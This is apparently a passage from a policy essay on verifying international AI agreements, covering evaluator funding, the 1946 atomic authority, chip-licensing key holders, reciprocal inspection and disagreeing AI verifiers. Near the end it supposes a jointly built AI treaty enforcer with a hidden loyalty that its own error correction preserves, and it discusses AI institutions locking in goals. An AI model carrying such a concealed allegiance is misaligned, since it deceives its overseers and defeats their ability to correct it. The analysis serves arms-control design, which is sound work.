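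It is hard to fund evaluators without making them dependent on whoever pays. METR can afford to refuse fees because, according to its funding update, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few organizations could raise that much, and those that did would still depend on their donors, much as the IAEA depends on voluntary contributors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it offered to pay all its outside assessors and never made payment depend on the result. But it also required them to submit their work for approval before publication, and a fixed fee does little to protect an evaluator's independence if the customer can block the report.

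Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes stricter legal rules that would require developers of the most advanced models to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the company, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. A fee paid by the company would be a financial tie, so the money would have to come through a common pool or a public agency. The assignment system would serve the same purpose as random assignment did in Gujarat.

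California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in court. Licensing can exclude incompetent certifiers, but if developers can choose among the licensed ones, certifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and barred them from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it. That would have kept companies from rewarding a favorable audit with an immediate job, but not with one a year later.

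The most workable arrangement would probably draw on the companies' expertise without letting them control the evaluations. A public body could assign evaluators, pay them from a levy on all developers and decide disputes over redactions. Companies would still explain their systems and could still ask to protect trade secrets, but refusing access would break the law rather than just end a contract. A government running this system could misuse it, especially against foreign companies.

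### What international bodies can check

Governments have so far cooperated most on evaluation methods. The United States and nine other governments, including Britain, share methods for evaluating AI models through an international network, which has published recommended practices and open questions. China is not a member. Common methods would make it easier for rivals to compare results, but they don't give anyone access to unreleased models.

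In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them. They summarize published research, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI. The panel can't inspect a data center or require a company to hand over a model, so whoever captured it would have more influence over what governments believe about AI in general than over any verdict on a particular state.

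The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but the announcement did not include joint tests or give either country's evaluators access to the other's unreleased models. CAISI can test DeepSeek's published models without China's permission, and Chinese researchers can test American models that are open to the public. Each government would still have to rely on the other's word about the unreleased models that an AI treaty would most need to cover.

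## Whether a trusted verifier becomes a center of power

If the United States and China agreed on a verifier for their unreleased models, it would have more power than any of today's evaluators, and both governments would want to control it. In 1946 the American government proposed a comparably powerful body for atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused, saying it could not trust the majority that would run it. An AI verifier need not be that powerful. Its operators would have little power over anyone if it only tested models and reported the results, but the ability to switch off a country's computers would make it worth capturing even if it never published a finding.

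### The atomic authority of 1946

In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international authority should own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. Five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. It is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

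Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspection alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out whether a lawful mine was secretly supplying a weapons program. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would be the only lawful operator of uranium and thorium mines and would own the plants that could make bomb material. Any other mine would be illegal whatever its owner intended, so inspectors would only have to find it. Governments could run safer reactors under license, with fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would also study atomic explosives, on the view that only the best-informed agency could tell safe activities from dangerous ones.

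The consultants knew that the Authority's plants would be worth seizing, and that its guards could never hold off the army of the country around them. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. According to the text on Atomic Archive, the government would also need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, so the seizure would give other countries warning. The consultants wanted to leave as much as possible in national and private hands, in case centralizing authority made "the price of security seem too high".

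Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added penalties. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", according to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The offenses would include interfering with the Authority or running a dangerous project without its license, so other governments could punish a state merely for resisting the Authority. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working. The delegates received the speech warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

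Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, wanted to start instead with a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled to Washington. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time, so it alone would have had to destroy any.

In March 1947, Gromyko told the Security Council that the Authority's majority might make one-sided decisions and that the Soviet Union could not count on its goodwill, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). This was his main objection to the Authority, and he refused to let the Soviet Union hand over "the fate of its national economy" to such a body. He also wanted strict limits on what inspectors could see, and insisted that only the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, should punish violators.

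The voting record supports his prediction about the majority. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). The General Assembly endorsed a version of it in 1948 by 40 votes to 6. A similar majority on the Authority's board could have decided where to build reactors and who got fuel.

But a fairer voting rule might not have saved the plan. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, which it tested in 1949. Gromyko's objection is still a sound point about the design, because a permanent majority could have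 used its lawful powers to favor one side even if nobody had bribed or threatened the Authority's staff.

### Four kinds of power

The Authority would have combined four powers: seeing secrets, declaring guilt, switching systems off, and being indispensable. Designers of an AI verifier can try to keep these powers apart.

UNSCOM's history shows why governments want access to what inspectors see. An AI verifier could see much more than a human inspector, and even sensors designed to hide a secret may reveal it. For example, Harack and colleagues describe a speculative way to check military AI without revealing its location. Estia and Norland would both inspect a set of AI chips and seal them in a shipping container. Estia could then move the container anywhere, while sensors kept reporting to Norland that nobody had opened it. But Norland might set off electromagnetic pulses or small earthquakes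 at different places and use the exact times the sensors registered them to calculate where the container was. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder.

A verifier gains influence by declaring guilt only if other governments believe the verdict and act on it, and they may do neither. The Bush administration rejected the IAEA's conclusions about Iraq in 2003, and the votes against Iran in 2025 and 2026 did not by themselves restore inspectors' access. A widely trusted verifier would have more influence, so a false verdict from it would also be more valuable to anyone who could arrange one.

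Whoever can switch systems off needs no one else's agreement to do it. If Estia's banks and hospitals rely on chips that need permission to run, withholding that permission imposes a sanction immediately. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has this power. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have had a slower version, because it could have refused to supply fuel. A Soviet delegate complained that the control body could very easily paralyze the development of many countries.

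A verifier may also become indispensable because many other arrangements depend on it. Harack and colleagues point out that a company could use one verification system to show that it complied with a global treaty, European law and its own country's rules. This would save money, but if the operator stopped issuing results, the company would lose all of that proof at once. Governments could also become dependent if they gave up their own inspectors and laboratories because the shared verifier seemed good enough. The operator could then demand a larger budget or looser oversight, and members would struggle to refuse.

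### What a neutral host could do

Harack and colleagues argue that a country hosting a neutral data center for compliance checks would gain little diplomatic or military power. If several countries hosted such centers, none could win concessions by threatening to close its own. They also note that the inspected party keeps control of its hardware and data. This seems right for a center that only runs tests. If one host closed its center, Estia could send its encrypted records to another while its own computers kept working.

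The same argument is weaker for a larger proposal they also discuss, in which states would train and run their models in neutral data centers. Checks would be simpler because the data would never have to leave the building. A state would also lose the chips if it left the agreement, which would make its promise to stay more believable. But if Estia kept 40 percent of its AI chips in a neutral country, that country could threaten to seize them over something unrelated to the treaty. Spreading the chips over several hosts would reduce the harm each could threaten, though two or three acting together could still do serious damage.

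A seized data center would also give other countries less warning than a seized reactor. In 1946 the consultants could assume that a country that seized nuclear plants would need at least a year to produce a useful number of bombs. A country that seized working AI chips might be running its own models on them within days, unless something locked the chips.

In the version of chip licensing that Harack and colleagues describe, a chip needs outside permission to run at full capacity. They consider three sources for that permission. If Estia ran the licensing system and Norland only watched, Estia could leave the agreement and keep all its chips working. If Norland ran it, Estia would risk losing full use of its chips by leaving, but Norland could also disable them for reasons of its own. The third option is for several parties, each holding a cryptographic key, to grant permission jointly.

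They note that rivals accept mutual vulnerability in nuclear strategy and might do the same here, with each side holding the other's licenses. But the comparison overlooks that governments seldom threaten a nuclear strike over a minor dispute, because the threat is hard to believe. A threat to slow a rival's chips for a week during a trade dispute would be believable, so governments would be tempted to make such threats more often.

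More test centers give Estia more places to go, but if every site must approve each license, each extra site is one more that can stop Estia's chips. The danger depends on how many approvals a license needs and who gives them.

### Five key holders

Suppose five states hold keys to Estia's chips. Each has a 10 percent chance of being captured, in which case it would approve a license that breaks the agreement. Each also has a 10 percent chance of refusing a license that Estia should get. Both figures are invented. Suppose also, for now, that each key holder acts independently of the others.

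If three approvals are enough, a wrongful license requires at least three captured key holders. The chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. Blocking a proper license takes three refusals, so it has the same chance. If all five must approve, a wrongful license is almost impossible, at 0.001 percent. But one refusal then blocks a proper license, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Under such a rule, as Harack and colleagues point out, every key holder has a veto, and anyone who destroyed a single key would prevent all future licenses. A system that needed three approvals would survive the loss of two keys.

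The results change a good deal if three of the five are such close allies that they refuse together and whoever captures one captures all three.

| Approvals needed | Wrongful license, all independent | Proper license blocked, all independent | Wrongful license, three allies | Proper license blocked, three allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% | 1.9% | 11% |
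| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.1% | 27% |

When three approvals are enough, the three allies can decide every license regardless of the other two keyholders. The chance of a wrongful license rises from 0.9 to 10 percent, and it would be higher still if someone could also capture one ally separately. Gromyko feared this arrangement, in which several nominal voters act as one. Requiring a fourth approval cuts the risk of a wrongful license to 1.9 percent, but the country then faces an 11 percent chance of losing a proper license, which is a lot to accept when its economy depends on the chips.

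A better arrangement would give two keys to Norland and an ally, two to Estia and an ally, and one to a neutral state, with three approvals needed. If each pair acts together, a wrongful license would require capturing at least two of the three groups, and the chance of that is 2.8 percent. The chance of a proper license being blocked is the same. But whenever Norland and Estia disagreed, the neutral state would decide. Both would try to win it over with trade, loans or threats, so the 10 percent estimate of its chance of capture would soon look too low.

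Real key holders are also least independent in a crisis, when a wrongly granted or blocked license would do the most harm. Longer licenses, lasting a year for example, would prevent a hostile majority from suddenly shutting down Estia's chips, but would also prevent the key holders from quickly stopping a real violation.

### Dividing the inspections between rivals

States can avoid creating a powerful center if they inspect each other. Brazil and Argentina, which had both run nuclear programs outside full international inspection, founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. The agency's governing commission has two members from each country, so neither country can outvote the other. The IAEA inspects the same sites under a separate agreement and draws its own conclusions.

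An Argentine inspector in Brazil has little reason to be lenient, and a third country would have to win over both national groups to control the agency. But two neighbors might agree to be lenient with each other, which is one reason other countries still want the IAEA there. Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design, and its main dispute over the screens, in 2004, was with the IAEA. Both countries also declined for decades to sign the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. This shows that the two could have a common interest against outside inspectors, but it isn't evidence of collusion, since each had its own objections to the protocol.

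ABACC has lasted more than 30 years, which is encouraging. But it began after elected governments in Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, so its record is weaker evidence about states that still expect to fight each other.

Under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. They used no international inspectors, so there was no third party to capture. But either side could end the inspections. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The treaty expired in 2026.

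Reciprocal inspection also leaves nobody to settle a dispute. Starting in 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations too. No outside body had the authority to examine both claims, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. An independent inspectorate might not have saved the treaty, since Russia could have kept inspectors away from the missile, but other countries would have had more evidence to judge by than the two governments' claims.

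Purely reciprocal inspection becomes complicated with more than two members. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an AI agreement needs an international institution, though they think one is most useful when three or more states have to follow elaborate procedures together. They also suggest that outsiders might inspect at first, when rivals are most nervous about admitting each other, and that the rivals' own inspectors could take over later. Governments already review each other in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Teams of experts from member states assess how well another member is applying those rules.

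### When two AI verifiers disagree

Norland and Estia could also each build an AI verifier and run both on the same evidence. Suppose a cheater evades one verifier 20 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, like the two checks in the calculation by Harack and colleagues. The chance of evading both is 1 percent if the verifiers fail independently, but 5 percent if every trick that gets past the stronger one also gets past the weaker one. In that case, the weaker verifier adds nothing. Rival developers train their models on much of the same public text, so their verifiers could easily share some blind spots.

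The 1 percent figure also assumes that an alarm from either verifier is enough. Even with full independence, both verifiers would raise an alarm about a cheater in only 76 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.95), and only one would in 23 percent. If each verifier also raised false alarms for 5 percent of honest states, they would disagree about 9.5 percent of honest states.

If 30 percent of states cheat, as in the earlier example about captured monitors, a split result, in which only one verifier raises the alarm, leaves the chance of cheating at about 51 percent. The chance is about 63 percent if the stronger verifier raised the alarm and about 27 percent if the weaker one did. But to use these figures, Norland and Estia would have to agree on which verifier was stronger, and each would probably say its own.

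Somebody then has to decide what it means when the two verifiers disagree. If one alarm is enough to condemn Estia, Norland can condemn it by rigging its own verifier. If both must raise an alarm, Estia can protect itself by rigging the other verifier. A third verifier could break the tie, but like the neutral key holder, it would decide every disputed case and attract pressure from both sides.

The treaty could avoid this by treating a split result as a reason for more checks rather than as a verdict. The two sides would rerun the tests, compare the verifiers' work step by step, and send inspectors if they still could not explain the difference. If the verifiers still disagreed about how dangerous a model was, the two governments would have to negotiate. Divided verification therefore prevents one body from gaining the power to declare guilt, but it also increases the number of cases in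 which nobody can declare it.

### The argument that a verifier could last indefinitely

Governments can abolish any of the verifiers discussed so far. Some researchers have asked what would happen if AI became capable enough to run and defend such an institution without people. Carl Shulman discussed how advanced AI might affect arms control in a conference paper in 2009. He later returned to the durability of institutions in *AGI and lock-in*, which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do at least the range of intellectual work that people can.)

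They argue that human institutions drift from their founders' aims partly because each generation passes those aims on imperfectly. Writing helped, but a written constitution leaves out most of what its drafters would have said about new cases. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds, make many copies and correct any errors in them. If its members later disagreed about the original purpose, they could consult an unchanged copy of a system that understood it.

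An institution staffed by AI systems could also stay loyal to its goals for longer than one staffed by people, who retire, quarrel and change their minds. If an AI system's goals drifted, the institution could replace it with an earlier copy. If the most powerful states gave the institution enough economic and military strength, no outsider could overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it could then pursue the same goals for at least millions of years.

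Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar process. Decision makers would write a constitution, build an AGI whose goal was to enforce it, and give that AGI the power to do so. The paper presents this as one of several developments that could fix the course of the future, without expressing much confidence that any of them will happen.

An AI trusted to enforce a treaty indefinitely would be attractive for arms control. A state may reject a treaty it would otherwise like because it fears that its rival's next government will abandon it. If both sides trusted the AI to enforce the terms, that fear would disappear, and they might agree to disarm much further than they would dare to today.

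But the methods would work for almost any goal. *AGI and lock-in* describes ultra-stable institutions that could pursue a wide variety of values, and the same methods could preserve one state's rule as easily as a fair treaty. Suppose Norland's engineers hid a loyalty to Norland in the jointly built enforcer. The error correction meant to protect the treaty would then protect that loyalty too. Corrupt officials in a human inspectorate eventually retire or are forced out by scandal, but the enforcer would keep restoring itself from old copies that contain the same loyalty.

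The argument depends on several conditions that do not yet hold. Developers would need to give an AI a precise goal and keep that goal from changing, and rivals would need to confirm what the goal was. Given how badly auditors did in the UK AI Security Institute's blind test, no sensible government should trust an enforcer based on current audits, though governments desperate to end an arms race might do so anyway. Governments would also have to give the enforcer weapons or control of something equally vital. An AI that only reported its findings could not make anyone's domination last, because governments could ignore it.

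A less extreme version of this risk could arise without AGI. If a licensing system controlled most of the world's AI chips for 30 years, a state that captured it early could slow its rivals for the rest of that period while advancing its own technology. By the end, the rivals might be too weak to demand a change. This seems a more practical worry for treaty designers than an institution that lasts for millions of years, and the same safeguards apply to both.

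### What the safeguards cost

An expiry date, or sunset clause, would force members to decide periodically whether they still wanted the verifier. The nonproliferation treaty began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, after seeing how it worked. A captured verifier would lose its powers unless its patron could win the renewal vote.

A verifier that needs periodic renewal may lapse even if it is honest. If five states must all agree to each renewal, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the verifier has a 41 percent chance of lapsing at the first renewal and about a 79 percent chance of lapsing within three. Russia ended the UN's North Korea panel this way, with a single vote. If three votes out of five are enough, the chance of a lapse within three renewals falls to about 2.5 percent, but three allies could then keep a captured verifier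 going. A known end date also encourages states to prepare for the verifier's expiry by stockpiling chips or training staff for work that the treaty still forbids.

Designers could limit the expiry date to the power to switch systems off. If members failed to renew that power, the chips would run without licenses, but inspectors would keep their access and the obligations would remain. A state waiting to cheat would still gain from the lapse, but much less than if all monitoring ended.

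A right of exit would let a single state escape a captured verifier without persuading the others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. A notice period protects the remaining members only if it is longer than the time the departing state needs to build something dangerous. For AI, the time needed could shrink whenever developers find more efficient training methods.

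The right to leave would also mean little if the departing state could not take its computers with it. If Estia's chips stopped working on the day it left, few governments in its position would use the right, whatever Norland had promised. If the chips unlocked at the end of the notice period, Estia could leave, but so could a state that had planned all along to cheat. Harack and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which states would train models only in large data centers at known locations but could run finished models in sealed containers at secret ones. If a state began to leave, its rivals could threaten its training sites but could not easily destroy the AI its armed forces already used, so they would have less to gain from attacking first. This would preserve the departing state's security, but it would also leave that state with working military AI that nobody was checking any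 longer.

A human appeal process would give people the final say over an automated verdict. Harack and colleagues describe assessors who would examine the disputed evidence inside a neutral data center and send out only one bit, indicating whether the state had complied. They might signal it with a flag that observers could see from a distance. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, the treaty might bar them from working for any government or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

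Such an appeal could correct an obvious mistake by the verifier, but it would make the process slower and easier to influence, and outsiders would get only a one-bit answer without the reasons behind it. The assessors also might not be very independent of the machine. Nobody can read a training set of many terabytes, so they would rely on software to select what to read, possibly the same software whose verdict was under appeal.

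The treaty would also have to specify whether the chips keep running while the assessors deliberate. Baruch argued in 1946 that the bomb "does not wait upon debate", and anyone who believed that a dangerous model was in training would want the chips shut off before the hearing. Estia would then lose the use of its computers because of an accusation alone. If the chips stayed on until the hearing ended, a guilty state could finish training and copy the model. The two sides could agree to run the chips at reduced capacity during an appeal, or to stop only the disputed training run, but stopping a single run would require a licensing system that could tell one job from another, which would expose more of Estia's secrets.
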